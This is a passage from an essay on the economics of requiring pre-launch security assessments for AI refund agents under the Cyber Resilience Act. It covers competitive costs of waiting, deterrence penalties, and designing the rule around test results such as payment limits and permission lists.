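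The usual reply is that if every company has to wait, none of them loses customers to rivals by waiting. Suppose the company in the example has four rivals, and $60,000 of its $150,000 weekly cost comes from customers who would go to them. If all five have to wait, each week costs the company $90,000, or $540,000 for the whole review. Waiting saves it $600,000, so waiting is worthwhile even without a fine.

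This advantage disappears easily. If one rival launches early and takes a quarter of those customers, waiting costs $105,000 a week and $630,000 in all. The company would then do slightly better by breaking the rule too. An expected penalty of a little over $30,000 would deter it, such as a 1% chance of a fine just above $3 million. But if the early rival takes all of the customers who would have left, the gain from breaking the rule returns to $300,000, and the expected penalty has to be ten times as large.

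The objection is therefore strongest where competitors can legally avoid the rule. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, one seller of a refund agent may have to assess it because customers install it, while a rival avoids the duty by running the same agent on its own servers. The rival then gets a head start for a reason unrelated to security. It would be better to apply the same requirement to both.

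A rule that covers every company may cost careful companies less than careless ones. A company that already builds threat models has much of the material the Act requires, and Orrick notes that it can reuse an assessment for similar products with similar risks. A careless company has to start from nothing. The careful company loses this advantage if regulators ask for long forms that have little to do with a real review, because it then has to do the work twice.

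A common requirement needn't delay every company equally. A fixed six-week wait would be far too long for an agent that books meeting rooms and perhaps too short for one that pays out money. If the rule instead specifies what a company must show before launch, such as tested payment limits and a list of the agent's permissions, a company that finds a faster way to test can launch sooner.

Large retailers could introduce such a requirement before December 2027 by asking every seller of refund agents for the same test results, wherever the agent runs. Small shops would benefit without asking, if the seller gives them the version it tested and leaves the payment limits switched on.
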